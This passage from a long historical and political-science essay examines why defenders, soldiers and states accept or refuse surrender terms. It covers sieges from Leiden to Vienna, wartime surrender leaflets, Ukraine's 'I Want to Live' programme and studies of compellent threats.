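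Meanwhile the rebels were opening the sluices that kept the sea off the surrounding farmland. A carpenter named Peter van der Mey had slipped out of the town to ask for this, with letters hidden in a hollow stick. He lost the stick on his way back, and the replies reached Don Fadrique. In them Orange ordered his officers to flood the country at any cost to save the town. Don Fadrique might have taken a threat by the rebels to flood their own crops as a bluff if a herald had delivered it, but he read it in orders not meant for him. He withdrew on 8 October.

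### The council at Leiden

The Spaniards then moved south to Leiden. They blockaded it through the winter, left in March 1574 to meet an invasion from Germany, and came back in late May under Francisco de Valdés. Leiden had done little to restock while they were away. On 9 August Valdés wrote to Alba, who was by then in Spain, that the rich in Leiden were living on half a pound of bread a day and most other people on carrots, other vegetables and fruit. He had built forts within gunshot of the city on every side to stop the residents from grazing their cows. He thought they would surrender soon.

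On 5 September Leiden received letters from Valdés and from Johan van Mathenesse, a Dutch nobleman on the king's side, offering a pardon and allowing two days to reply. Johan van der Does describes the town council's argument over them in *Defeatism in Leiden during the Siege*, a letter he wrote to Orange on 7 September. The letter is a rare record of defenders debating whether to surrender, though van der Does was firmly on one side.

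His kinsman Jacob van der Does spoke first against the offer. He said the council should ask the men of Naarden, Zutphen, Haarlem and Mechelen about the promise of pardon. The rebels had cut the dykes so that a fleet could sail to Leiden across the fields, but Mathenesse had written that the water would never get there because it could not flow uphill. Jacob answered that the people of Rotterdam, Gouda and Schiedam lived in ports, knew as much about water levels as Mathenesse did, and would not have flooded their own countryside unless they were sure of the result.

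That was a better argument than the Melians had for expecting Sparta, because Leiden's friends had already paid for the rescue with their own crops. (It did not prove that the rescue would work. The ports could have been wrong about the water.)

Johan attacked the offer itself. He said the Spaniards had called each earlier pardon the last, yet they kept sending more and would happily grant another twenty-five if they noticed any interest. After so many final offers, Leiden had little reason to hurry over this one. The repeated offers also made him suspect a trap, since the writers had just said that Leiden's crimes were too terrible to pardon.

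Most of the magistrates disagreed with the two men. They said that necessity breaks an oath, and that Orange's side had broken its word first by failing to raise the siege on the appointed date. Medieval respite agreements rested on the same idea. Two days later the council considered a motion not to reject the pardon. The town secretary, a strong supporter of Orange, then announced that every man would have to sign his own vote. The majority settled for writing to Orange first and asking the Spaniards for a safe-conduct so that a few people could see him.

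The council was still stalling when storms drove the sea inland. The water rose around the Spanish forts, and Valdés retreated. The rebel fleet brought food to Leiden on 3 October. By then, thousands of people in the city had died of hunger and plague.

### How much the massacres mattered

Parker considers the massacres an important reason for Spain's failure. The Catholic majority in Holland and Zeeland had at first tried to avoid choosing a side, but he says Alba's brutality drove them to support Orange. After Haarlem, both Catholics and Calvinists were terrified of letting Spanish troops in. In 1575 the citizens of Oudewater set their town on fire so that the Spaniards would not capture it intact.

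But Parker does not think courage alone could have saved them. The province was close to being an island, and the rebels held the main shipyards, so they could replace lost ships and the Spaniards could not. The Spanish army cost an estimated 1.2 million florins a month. Philip was also paying for a war with the Ottomans in the Mediterranean, which his advisers nearly always put first when they had to choose. Luis de Requesens, who replaced Alba, wrote in October 1574 that there would not be enough time or money in the world to take the 24 rebel towns of Holland one by one at the current speed. Parker is confident that mutinies saved both Alkmaar and Leiden, but at Leiden the flood seems to have done more, although a mutiny in the spring of 1574 had delayed the second siege.

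Water and strong walls made each siege slow, slow sieges used up the money, and unpaid soldiers mutinied. This mattered only because the towns had to be besieged one at a time. If Haarlem's magistrates had brought home a decent offer in December 1572, and other towns had surrendered after Haarlem as they had in Friesland, Requesens might not have faced the 24 towns he complained about.

The next decade gives this view some support. Antwerp had water, superb defences and more Protestant households than Catholic ones, but it still surrendered in 1585 after a year's siege. Philip's commander by then was Alexander Farnese, who was deliberately more merciful than Alba and gave Antwerp's Protestants four years to convert or leave. However, peace in the Mediterranean also gave Farnese far more money, so it is hard to say how many of his successes came from better terms.

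### Breaches at Sivas and Famagusta

Alba's brutality did him serious harm, but other conquerors broke their promises and suffered little for it. In August 1400 Timur, the Central Asian conqueror also known as Tamerlane, besieged Sivas, an Ottoman city in eastern Anatolia. After about three weeks his miners had brought down parts of the wall, and the city asked for mercy. Johann Schiltberger, a Bavarian soldier who later served Timur as a captive, writes that the governor begged Timur not to shed the garrison's blood, and that Timur agreed. Timur then buried the soldiers alive. Schiltberger puts their number at 5,000, and other writers say 3,000 or 4,000. The story of the promise comes mostly from foreigners and enemies, so it may have been embellished, but few people doubt the burials.

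Like the Spartans who gave the Plataeans their trial, Timur had kept to the wording of his promise. Anyone who heard about it would have known not to trust him. Even so, Damascus negotiated with him about five months later. An Egyptian army had come to defend the city but gone home, and the city's leading men saw no other way out. They paid a huge ransom for their safety. Timur demanded more, and in March 1401 his soldiers sacked and burned the city.

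In 1402 Timur fought the Ottoman sultan Bayezid at Ankara, and many of Bayezid's troops changed sides during the battle. They came from principalities that Bayezid had recently annexed, and their former rulers were in Timur's camp, so they had someone besides Timur to trust.

Famagusta was a Venetian port on Cyprus, which the Ottomans invaded in 1570. That September they stormed Nicosia, the capital, massacred much of its population, and sent the Venetian governor's head to Famagusta as a warning. The castle of Kyrenia surrendered, but Famagusta held out until its food and gunpowder had almost run out. On 1 August 1571 its commander, Marcantonio Bragadin, agreed to terms that let his soldiers sail to Crete on Ottoman ships and the inhabitants stay unharmed or leave.

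Four days later Bragadin went to hand over the keys to the Ottoman commander, Lala Mustafa Pasha. Mustafa accused him of killing Muslim prisoners and demanded a hostage to guarantee the safe return of the ships. Bragadin refused. Mustafa's men killed the officers who had come with him, cut off Bragadin's ears and nose, and flayed him alive about two weeks later. They also enslaved many soldiers already on board the ships.

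The news reached the fleet that Venice, Spain and the Pope had assembled, shortly before it met the Ottomans at Lepanto on 7 October. Many histories say that anger over Bragadin helped to hold a quarrelsome alliance together, and the Ottomans lost most of their ships. But the allies had set out looking for a battle before they heard. Venice gave up Cyprus in 1573 anyway. Nor did the breach make Ottoman promises worthless for good. The Venetians in Candia, on Crete, surrendered on terms in 1669, and the Ottomans let them leave. (They had held out for 21 years first.)

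Famagusta was the last Venetian stronghold on Cyprus, so Mustafa had no other town on the island to persuade. Timur did have more cities ahead of him, but the people of Damascus had lost their army and had little choice but to risk trusting him. Alba had yet to take most of Holland, where towns could refuse him with some hope of surviving. Breaking surrender terms seems to harm the conqueror when the people who hear about it have a real alternative to surrender and he lacks the resources to take them all by force.

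The Mongols met that problem in Egypt. In 1260, two years after Baghdad fell, Hülegü sent envoys to Cairo to demand submission. The Persian historian Rashid al-Din, who worked for Hülegü's descendants, writes that one emir at a council in Cairo listed the rulers Hülegü had killed after promising them safety, including the caliph, and warned that Hülegü would do the same to them. Rashid al-Din may have composed the speech himself, but he had no obvious motive to invent such an argument against his employers' family.

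### Where help came from

The Mamluks, soldiers who had started out as slaves and then taken power in Egypt, refused to surrender and won. The table lists their refusal alongside four others, one of which failed.

| | Help the defenders expected | Why they expected it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diaoyucheng, 1259 | A river fleet of the Song dynasty | The fortress guarded the way into the rest of Song China | The Mongols drove the fleet back, but their ruler died and they withdrew |
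| Cairo, 1260 | None from outside | | The Mamluks marched out and won at Ain Jalut |
| Malta, 1565 | A Spanish army from Sicily | Sicily would be exposed if Malta fell | The main force landed after sixteen weeks |
| Famagusta, 1571 | A Christian fleet | Venice had got reinforcements through in January | The fleet was still gathering in Sicily when the town surrendered |
| Vienna, 1683 | German and Polish armies | Poland had signed a treaty that spring | They arrived after two months and routed the besiegers |

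Diaoyucheng stood on a steep hill above a river bend in Sichuan, with ponds and farmland inside its walls. The Great Khan Möngke besieged it in person from early 1259, and sent a Chinese official who had already defected to him to persuade the garrison to surrender. The commander, Wang Jian, executed the official. Möngke died in August, of disease or a wound, depending on the source. Food and walls let the defenders hold out until then, but they could not have planned on his death, just as Hezekiah could not have planned on an epidemic in the Assyrian camp.

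The fortress held out for another twenty years and surrendered only in 1279, when the Song dynasty was almost finished. The Mongols promised its last commander that they would spare the people, and they kept their promise. By then Khubilai, Möngke's brother, wanted to govern China, so he had his own reasons to be generous.

Möngke's death also helped Egypt. When Hülegü heard of it, he took most of his army back east and left his general Kitbuqa in Syria with perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 men. The Mamluk sultan Qutuz killed Hülegü's envoys and displayed their heads on a gate of Cairo. Several of his emirs had been reluctant to fight, but the Mongols were notorious for never forgiving the murder of an envoy. Surrender was now worth almost nothing to anyone in Cairo, so even the reluctant emirs had a reason to march. The Mamluks met Kitbuqa at Ain Jalut, in Palestine, on 3 September 1260, killed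 him and destroyed his army.

The defenders of Malta had less reason to distrust the offer. The island belonged to the Knights of St John, a Catholic military order, and in 1522 the Ottoman sultan Suleiman had let the same order leave Rhodes with its weapons after a six-month siege. In June 1565 his army took Fort St Elmo, at the mouth of Malta's main harbour, after a month of assaults, and killed nearly all of its 1,500 defenders. The Ottoman commander then offered the remaining knights the same terms as at Rhodes, but their Grand Master, Jean de Valette, refused. By the first section's figures for a trusted and merciless conqueror, refusing made sense only if he had a better than even chance of holding out, or if he valued his order's position on Malta, or a martyr's death, far above a safe voyage to Sicily, as he may well have.

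The viceroy of Sicily, a cousin of the Duke of Alba, hesitated because he feared losing Spain's fleet. He got about 700 men into the defences in early July. His main force of some 8,000 or more landed on 7 September, and the Ottomans, worn out by disease and losses, left within a week. Spain had a strong interest in saving Malta, but Valette had to wait all summer for Spain to act on it.

Vienna had the best reason of all to expect relief, because Emperor Leopold and King Jan Sobieski of Poland had each promised to come if the Ottomans besieged the other's capital. When the grand vizier Kara Mustafa arrived on 14 July 1683 and called on Vienna to surrender, its commander, Ernst Rüdiger von Starhemberg, refused. A few days later the people of Perchtoldsdorf, a nearby market town, surrendered on a promise of safety and the Ottomans massacred them, which must have discouraged Vienna from reconsidering.

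Kara Mustafa advanced by digging and mining rather than by one great assault. Historians have often suggested that he wanted Vienna to surrender because its wealth would then go to him and the sultan, whereas soldiers could loot a city they had stormed. If so, he gave the city's rescuers time to arrive by holding out for a surrender. By early September his mines had opened large breaches, and disease and fighting had put much of the garrison out of action. Sobieski and his allies came down from the hills on 12 September.

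Famagusta also had reason to hope for relief. Its ally had a fleet, and some 1,600 men had already reached it by sea. Venice, Spain and the Pope signed their alliance in May 1571, and the ships they promised sailed, but too late. The three governments had to agree before acting, whereas Vienna's treaty was already in place when its siege began.

### The sieges people remember

Alkmaar celebrates its relief every year on 8 October and Leiden on 3 October, but Haarlem has no such holiday. Successful refusals make better stories than failed ones and leave more survivors to tell them, so any collection of famous sieges will make resistance look safer than it was.

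The killing of envoys is a good example. Qutuz killed Mongol envoys before Ain Jalut and became a hero. But Sultan Muhammad of Khwarazm killed a Mongol ambassador and lost his empire, and the people of Suqnaq killed one and were themselves killed within days. Someone who knew only about Ain Jalut might think that murdering envoys is a bold way to unite a country.

The Spaniards besieged Mons, Haarlem, Alkmaar, Leiden, Oudewater and Zierikzee between 1572 and 1576, and took all of them except Alkmaar and Leiden. The list is incomplete, and it leaves out towns that gave in before a siege could start. But if one besieged town in three could expect to survive, then by the first section's figures a town that saw a 0.9 chance of the Spaniards keeping their word should have surrendered, because fighting made sense only if its chance of surviving was above 0.54. A town that trusted them at only 0.3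 was right to fight, because it needed a chance of surviving above just 0.18.

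## Campaigns to make soldiers surrender

A soldier thinking of surrendering can rarely argue over an offer for days or ask for a safe-conduct to discuss it, as Leiden's council could. He has to leave his position without his own side shooting him, get the enemy to hold their fire, and survive as a prisoner. Armies in the Second World War dropped billions of leaflets, some of which explained how to do this. Ukraine now gives such instructions by phone and drone.

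### The soldier's risks

A soldier's chance of surviving surrender is the product of his chances of getting past each of the three risks. If he has a 0.9 chance of getting away from his own side, a 0.8 chance that the enemy will accept his surrender, and a 0.95 chance of surviving captivity, his overall chance is about 0.68. If he cares only about staying alive, he should fight on only if fighting gives him a better chance than that.

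Deadly prison camps alone can make surrender a worse choice than fighting on. Lynn's *Leaving the Fight* (2025) reports that 3.3 million of the 5.7 million Soviet soldiers the Germans captured in the Second World War died. That makes the chance of surviving captivity 0.42 and the overall chance of surviving surrender 0.30, so a soldier who knew this could reasonably fight on in a nearly hopeless battle.

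Armies deliberately make it more dangerous for their own soldiers to take the first step toward surrender. Stalin's Order No. 270 of 1941 treated soldiers who surrendered as deserters and made their families liable to arrest. German military courts passed about 30,000 death sentences during the war, and Weapons and Warfare puts the number carried out at 21,000 or more. On one part of the Stalingrad front, the German courts passed 364 death sentences in just over a week.

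The enemy may not want prisoners either. The historian Niall Ferguson called this the captor's dilemma in a 2004 article, which *Niall Ferguson's Political Economy Approach to Prisoner Taking and Prisoner Killing* (Dollery and Parsons, 2007) summarises and criticises. Prisoners can provide information and labour, serve as hostages, and encourage their comrades to surrender too, but most of the benefit goes to the army. The soldier who has to decide on the spot bears most of the danger, because the surrender may be a trick, and his unit has to spare men for an escort.

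British and Canadian soldiers on the Western Front in the First World War killed prisoners for much the same reasons, and also for revenge. Some had heard of Germans who waved a white flag and then opened fire. One British instructor told his trainees that every prisoner meant a day's rations gone.

### Why soldiers give up

The best-known explanation comes from Shils and Janowitz (1948), two sociologists who had studied German morale for Allied intelligence. In *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II*, they concluded from interrogations, captured documents and regular polls of prisoners that a German infantryman fought mainly for the men in his own company. Allied attacks on Nazi ideas hardly affected him while the company held together and looked after him, but he became much more likely to surrender once it broke up.

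The historian Omer Bartov disputed this account, noting that casualties on the Eastern Front repeatedly destroyed companies, yet the survivors kept fighting. According to *Psychology of "comradeship" in Hitler's armies* (2023), he instead attributed this to racist hatred of the enemy, harsh discipline, and brutalising living conditions. The historian Thomas Kühne combines both kinds of explanation. Combining them seems sensible, because Shils and Janowitz relied mostly on men who had surrendered to the Western Allies, and surrender in the east was far more dangerous.

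Ferguson puts more weight on how captors behave. In a lecture that the Independent printed as *You don't win wars just by killing people*, he said that if killing more of the enemy won total wars, the Germans should have won. He thinks the Second World War lasted so long partly because soldiers were afraid to surrender, and that German and Japanese resistance ended only when the Allies began to encourage surrender.

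Dollery and Parsons think this fits the Eastern Front but not the war as a whole. Italians surrendered in large numbers in Abyssinia, as did hundreds of thousands of Axis troops in North Africa, well before the Allies had refined their methods. In the Pacific, American appeals achieved very little until the Japanese emperor announced on the radio that the war was over.

In *Why Do Soldiers Give Up on the Battlefield?* (2012), the political scientist Ryan Grauer starts from self-preservation. He argues that wars end when soldiers on the losing side come to find surrender more attractive than fighting on, and that the way people think under threat helps explain when they give up. This can explain why a soldier might fight one day and surrender the next, although his training and his opinion of Hitler have not changed. It explains less well why some soldiers keep fighting when surrender is plainly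 safer.

### How surrender spreads

A soldier's chances also depend on what other soldiers do. His unit may hold if everyone fights, but if most of the men leave, he risks his life for nothing. Lehmann and Zhukov (2017) argue in *Until the Bitter End?* that soldiers therefore watch for signs that others are giving up, and that one mass surrender makes the next more likely.

They tested this on 597 battles from 82 wars between states, fought from 1939 to 2011. They made a separate entry for each pair of opponents in a battle, 1,720 in all, and asked whether earlier surrenders in the same war predicted how many soldiers gave up. Their models allowed for lasting differences between armies and between wars, and some also included the size of the battle and the balance of forces. The table gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in each factor. (A standard deviation measures how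 much something typically varies, and the number surrendering is on a logarithmic scale.)

| What had happened earlier in the war | Change in the number surrendering, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Soldiers of the same army surrendered | +0.27 |
| Soldiers of other armies surrendered to the same enemy | +0.24 |
| Soldiers of the same army surrendered nearby | +0.23 |
| Soldiers of other armies surrendered to the same enemy nearby | +0.19 |
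| Generals or admirals of the same army surrendered | +0.13 to +0.25 |
| The army suffered heavy casualties, or lost more men than it killed or wounded | No clear effect |

One simulation modelled an average summer battle for the Soviet army in the Second World War. When the number of recent Soviet prisoners rose from zero to 300,000, roughly the number captured at Smolensk in 1941, the expected number of soldiers surrendering in the next battle rose from about 69,000 to 297,000.

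The result for casualties suggests that soldiers surrender when they hear that others have done so, and that news of heavy losses alone does not have this effect. But the data count prisoners, many of whom never chose to surrender. A surrounded army will have men captured in several neighbouring battles, whatever they have heard. The controls probably remove only part of this problem.

The enemy's promises seem to matter when combined with the example of earlier surrenders. Surrender spread from battle to battle only when the enemy had ratified the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect prisoners, but ratification by itself did not predict more surrenders.

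### What the leaflets said

*Some Psychological Lessons From Leaflet Propaganda in World War II* (1949), by Martin Herz, the chief leaflet writer at Allied headquarters in Europe, describes how his team rewrote its leaflets after testing them on prisoners.

The most famous leaflet was the safe-conduct pass, which asked Allied soldiers to treat the bearer well. Like the sealed letter Jebe gave to Nishapur, it was an assurance that a person could hold. By the sixth printing, the German text was above the English, with a note that the English was a translation, so that the bearer knew what he would be showing the enemy. The writers had added Eisenhower's signature, then printed his name as well because Germans could not read the signature. They changed the colour from green to red to make the pass easier to see on the ground. They also stated that it was valid for one or several people, which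 suited men who did not want to leave their comrades.

Another leaflet instructed soldiers to put aside their weapons, helmets and belts, raise their arms, and wave a handkerchief or the leaflet. Larger groups were to surrender in good order under their senior sergeant or officer. These instructions also helped the captors, since a man who had followed them was less likely to be playing a trick.

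An offer can be too good to believe, which limits how far a conqueror can make up for distrust by promising more. One leaflet truthfully showed prisoners in North America playing billiards and listening to the radio. Herz's team tried it on Germans in a camp at Aversa in Italy. These prisoners said they would have surrendered earlier if they had known how well Aversa would treat them, but they still refused to believe the pictures. Other Germans laughed at the true claim that prisoners got eggs for breakfast. The team threw out the whole shipment and wrote a gloomier slogan, "Better Free Than a Prisoner-of-War, Better a Prisoner-of-War Than Dead".

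Herz aimed his leaflets at German soldiers who had lost hope of winning but would have been ashamed to desert. The leaflets praised German courage, blamed the defeat on Allied tanks and aircraft, and left the decision to the reader. Early Soviet leaflets told German soldiers to overthrow Hitler, which a private could not do. Herz thought such impossible demands made readers hostile.

Warnings had to be accurate. When the Allies landed at Anzio in Italy in January 1944, their leaflets predicted that the Germans would soon be encircled. The Germans contained the landing and dropped copies of the leaflet on the Americans. Herz concluded that a propagandist should not predict battles.

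In the 1991 Gulf War, the Americans predicted only what they controlled. They used some leaflets to warn a named Iraqi unit that B-52 bombers would attack it. After the attack, they used more leaflets to warn that the bombers would return. Soldiers could check the first warning before they had to decide how to respond to the second.

### Did the leaflets work?

The Western Allies dropped nearly six billion leaflets over Europe, and about 2.8 million Germans surrendered in the west between the Normandy landings and the end of April 1945. More than half of them surrendered that April, when Germany was collapsing. The surrender pass had circulated since the previous summer, so it can't explain why so many surrendered in April.

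The usual figures for the Gulf War are 29 million leaflets and about 87,000 Iraqi prisoners. An American survey of prisoners found that 98 per cent had seen a leaflet, 88 per cent had believed it, and 70 per cent said it had influenced their decision.

Those percentages are weaker evidence than they look. If nearly every Iraqi soldier had seen a leaflet, nearly every prisoner would have seen one too, even if the leaflets persuaded nobody. The interviewers could not question men who had read the same leaflets and fought on, or men who had died. Prisoners also had good reason to tell their captors that the leaflets had convinced them. And because the leaflets were dropped during more than five weeks of bombing, when the Iraqis often had little food, their effect is hard to separate from the effects of bombing and hunger.

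Herz had some evidence besides prisoners' memories, such as captured German reports on morale and the effort the Germans put into answering his leaflets. When the Allies announced that they would no longer ship prisoners to America, German propagandists claimed that the Allies were sending them to Siberia instead. That suggests the German command was worried about the leaflets, but it doesn't show how many men surrendered because of them. To find out, an army would have to choose at random which of several similarly placed units to drop leaflets on, and few commanders would agree to that during a war.

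The leaflets probably helped men who already wanted to give up. A soldier who has lost contact with his officers may not know when to raise his hands or where to walk, and a mistake could kill him.

### "I Want to Live"

Ukraine began its "I Want to Live" programme in September 2022, shortly before Russia called up 300,000 reservists. A Russian soldier or a relative contacts a hotline or a Telegram chatbot, and staff agree on a time and place for the handover. According to *Хочу жить* (2026), on the Russian-language site Komandiry Provala ("Commanders of Failure"), a drone then meets the soldier at the agreed point and leads him to the Ukrainian positions. In a 2022 training video, the Ukrainian army told Russian soldiers to follow the drone and to wait for another if it flew off to change its battery.

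Thousands have surrendered, according to official Ukrainian figures cited on the same site. The programme has an incentive to report a high number, and nobody knows how many of these men would have surrendered anyway.

The programme also reports on who the prisoners are. It estimates that one in ten prisoners in Ukrainian hands is not a Russian citizen, according to Radio Svoboda's *Хочу жити* (2026). In October 2026 it surveyed foreign prisoners from 54 countries. Stop Russian Recruiters' *Foreign Citizens in Russia's Army* (2026) reports that 47 per cent said they had signed up to get Russian citizenship, 21 per cent that someone had deceived them about the job, and 20 per cent that they wanted to get out of prison or avoid prosecution. Only 15 per cent said they had wanted to support Russia's actions. The survey asked why they had joined, not why they had stopped fighting, and captives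 may play down their enthusiasm for the war. Still, Shils and Janowitz would expect men with so little attachment to the army to give up early.

In July 2026 Ukrainian officials said they were holding 20 Russians who had surrendered for a second time, according to Novinky's *V ukrajinském zajetí je 20 ruských vojáků, kteří se vzdali už podruhé* ("Twenty Russian soldiers in Ukrainian captivity have surrendered for the second time"). That is a small number, but these men knew what Ukrainian captivity was like and chose it again, which is better evidence of tolerable treatment than any leaflet. Their return to the front also shows why a prisoner exchange is dangerous for someone who surrendered on purpose.

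Russia has worked hard to increase that danger. In September 2022 it made voluntary surrender a separate crime, and Komandiry Provala says courts now impose sentences of up to 15 years. Russian authorities also blocked the programme's website. Ukraine has released videos that it says show Russian drones attacking Russians trying to surrender. In February 2024 gunmen in Spain killed Maksim Kuzminov, a Russian pilot who had flown his helicopter to Ukraine the year before.

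The organisers say they will record men who surrender voluntarily as captured in battle, which would help protect them after an exchange. But the organisers also want publicity. According to Azattyq Asia's *Хочу жить* (2026), a labour migrant from Tajikistan ended up at the front after the Russian authorities detained him, and the organisers announced his surrender as the first by a Central Asian citizen through the programme. If Lehmann and Zhukov are right, news like this encourages other soldiers to surrender. It can also identify the man to Russian prosecutors.

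### Surrendering to machines

In February 1991, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait, waved white cloths at a small drone from the American battleship *Wisconsin*. They had learned that heavy shells tended to arrive soon after it appeared. The Lieber Institute's *Surrender as a Weapon* mentions a surrender to a remotely operated machine as a famous exception among tens of thousands of ordinary surrenders.

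Surrendering to machines is no longer so exceptional. In July 2025 Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade said it had used only drones and ground robots to capture a position in the Kharkiv region and the Russian soldiers in it. After one robot exploded at the dugout and a second approached, the soldiers held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender. Drones then led them to the Ukrainian lines.

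Machines remove much of the captor's dilemma over whether to trust a surrender. An operator several kilometres away is in no danger from a false white flag, so he can wait to see whether a soldier really has put down his rifle. But a small drone can't search a prisoner, bandage him or protect him on the walk across, when his own side may be watching. The soldier also has to communicate his surrender through a camera to an operator who may be about to attack him.

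### When captors kill prisoners

Both sides in Ukraine have killed men who had surrendered. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Executed at Least 345 Surrendered Soldiers and Killed 375 Ukrainians* gives a Ukrainian count of 345 executions after surrender and 375 deaths in captivity. In March 2023, United Nations monitors said they had documented that Ukrainian forces killed 25 Russian prisoners and Russian forces killed 15 Ukrainian prisoners. They also found that Russia routinely tortured prisoners, while Russians held by Ukraine reported abuse mostly in the first hours or days, before they reached an official camp.

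That early period matters most to a soldier deciding whether to surrender, and the authorities who make the promises have the least control over it. A video of one killing can reach soldiers who will never see a camp inspector's report.

In the Pacific in the 1940s, each side's killing of surrendering soldiers encouraged the other's. Lynn writes that the Japanese took few prisoners after April 1942, and that once the Americans realised this, they gave no quarter in return. Commanders who wanted prisoners for intelligence had to change their own men's behaviour first. According to one American report, only the promise of ice cream and three days' leave would stop soldiers from killing Japanese who tried to surrender.

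Such an effect is harder to show in Ukraine. Ukraine captured 858 more soldiers than Russia did in the first eight months of 2026, according to Odessa Journal's *Ukraine's pool of Russian prisoners for exchanges continues to grow*. Ukrainians may be fighting on because they have seen what can happen to prisoners, but the gap could equally come from a few successful operations. In one, near Lyman, a Ukrainian corps took more than 250 prisoners, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Third Army Corps Captures 250+ Russian Troops in Operation Vivaldi*.

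Exchanges give Ukrainian soldiers a practical reason to keep Russian prisoners alive, because each prisoner may be traded for a Ukrainian. Ferguson's list includes this benefit, and here the captor can benefit personally, since the person who comes home may be from his own unit.

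## Ultimatums between modern states and the problem of assurance

An army that keeps its prisoners alive can trade them for its own people, so it has a selfish reason to keep its promise to treat them well. A government that gives in to another government's ultimatum often can't rely on the other side having a similar reason to keep its word. It hands over a province or a weapons programme and then has to hope that the threat goes away.

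Schelling argued that a threat works only when paired with a promise to spare those who comply. In a footnote that the political scientist Pauly (2025) highlights in *The Art of Coercion*, Schelling gives the example of his own children, who defied him when they saw he was "mad already".

Whatever makes a threat believable can make the promise to spare those who comply less believable. A state with a large army on the border can attack a neighbour that accepts its demands as easily as one that refuses them. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma.

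In the first section's terms, strength lowers *h*, the target's chance of holding out, and may also lower *a*, the chance that the coercer keeps its terms. Suppose freedom is worth 100, kept terms 60 and defeat 20. A country with a 0.3 chance of holding out values resistance at 44. If it puts the chance of kept terms at 0.8, yielding is worth 48, so it yields. Now the coercer doubles its forces. The chance of holding out drops to 0.1 and resistance is worth only 28. But if trust drops to 0.4, yielding is worth 24, and the country fights. (If trust had dropped only to 0.5, yielding would be worth 30 and the extra forces would have done no harm.)

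### 210 threats

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) collects 210 ultimatums to see how often they work. In each, one state explicitly demanded a material change from another and threatened force. The dataset leaves out surprise attacks that came without a demand, threats against rebels, and cases where a state seized something first and then warned others to keep away. It also leaves out threats between states already at war, which excludes most of the summonses besiegers sent. The figures are therefore about governments deciding whether to risk a war.

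The targets complied in full 87 times, or 41.4 per cent.

| The challenger | Threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Spent less | 47 | 59.6% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 18.2% |
| Had no such advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| Mobilised or displayed its forces | 162 | 50.0% |
| Made no display | 48 | 12.5% |

Weaker challengers seem to do better than stronger ones. But challengers succeed more often when they display force, so believable threats still seem to matter. These simple comparisons don't account for how much the challenger wanted, and Sechser offers them only as a starting point. He notes that another study found states with a nuclear advantage tend to win crises more often.

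None of his variables records what happened to the targets that complied. In the autumn of 1939 the Soviet Union threatened Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and all three agreed to let in Soviet troops. The following summer it sent them new ultimatums, occupied them and annexed them. A count of compliance would rightly include the first round as a success for coercion, but a government reading the same history would learn not to comply.

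### Goliath's curse

In the autumn of 1939, the Soviet Union demanded land near Leningrad and a naval base from Finland, and offered a larger area of poorer land in return. Finland refused, lost the war that followed, and gave up more territory than the Soviets had first demanded. But the Soviet Union never occupied the country.

*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) uses the Finnish crisis to explain why strong states' threats fail. A country that gives in may get a reputation for giving in. Suppose a neighbour demands a province worth 20 to a small country, which would lose 50 by going to war. If this were the only demand, the country would yield. But suppose yielding would bring two more demands of the same size, each with a probability of 0.8, and fighting would prevent them. The country would then lose 52 on average by yielding, so it fights.

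The neighbour could solve this by asking for less or by paying something. A payment of 5 would bring the cost down to 47, and the small country would yield. Sechser argues that strong challengers tend to underestimate the target's hidden cost and so offer too little. They may also be more willing to risk a refusal, since it does them less harm.

*Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (Sechser 2018), a later study of more than 200 threats, finds that states give in more readily when they don't expect further challenges. This supports Sechser's account, but concern for reputation can also be a reason to give in. Treisman (2004) observes that a war uses up the money and soldiers a country needs to deter its other enemies, so a state with several enemies may be wise to appease one.

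The political scientists Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro offer a simpler explanation in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*. In their view, the target resists because it expects the coercer to come back for more whether or not it gives in, not because it wants to protect its reputation. The difference matters in practice because a payment can make up for a damaged reputation but does little for a government that expects an attack either way.

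### The threats nobody had to make

A more basic problem with Sechser's figures is that a great power's neighbours often give way before it threatens them. Suppose a great power wants something from 100 small countries. Eighty agree when asked, and seven of the other twenty give in when threatened. A historian who counts threats will report a success rate of 35 per cent, although 87 countries complied. A weak state gets less by asking and may make threats only when it has some unusual advantage, which would make its recorded threats look more effective than a great power's.

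Sechser acknowledges that states select themselves into crises in this way. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, apply similar reasoning to nuclear weapons. They expect a nuclear advantage to affect the outcome of a crisis when the two sides had not already considered it in deciding whether to enter. They put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30 per cent.

So the figures can't show that strength is a handicap. The failures may also have little to do with assurance. Strong states may ask for too much, such as the removal of the government they are threatening, or the target may not believe the threat. Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann argue in *Standoffs* that nuclear threats are not credible when the challenger's own survival is not at stake, because carrying them out would do too much harm to the challenger's interests.

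### An experiment with islands

Experiments avoid the selection problem because researchers decide who faces which coercer. In March 2018, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro gave a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans a story set in 2025, in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan controls and calls the Senkakus. China promises peaceful relations if the United States agrees and threatens to harass US forces in the region if it refuses.

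The researchers varied two details at random. Respondents read that either China or the United States had the stronger forces in the region. They also read that China had made a deal with Vietnam in 2020 to divide some other islands, and had either kept to it or pressed Vietnam for more.

On a five-point scale, Chinese superiority made the threat more believable by 0.45 points and the promise less believable by 0.21. A good record with Vietnam made the promise more believable by 0.35 points but had no clear effect on the threat's believability. A good record also made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist.

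The assurance dilemma therefore appeared but was mild. Respondents were less willing to resist a stronger China, because its added power made its threat more credible to a greater degree than it made its promise less credible. The researchers think the effect could reverse when the target already believes the threat and extra power adds little to its credibility. In this study, the typical respondent thought China was only as likely as not to carry out its threat.

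The study asked members of the public to act as advisers in a dispute over remote islands, which is very different from a cabinet deciding whether to disarm. The researchers expected officials to react in the same direction, and found similar results among the respondents who most resembled officials, but none of the respondents had anything to lose if China cheated.

### Punished for complying

Pauly gives several reasons why a coercer might bomb or blockade a country even after getting what it wanted, though doing so uses resources and would seem to bring no further gain. One reason is to make an example of someone. In 1975 Henry Kissinger called for air strikes on Cambodia even after the release of the crew of a captured American ship, to warn anyone else thinking of taking hostages.

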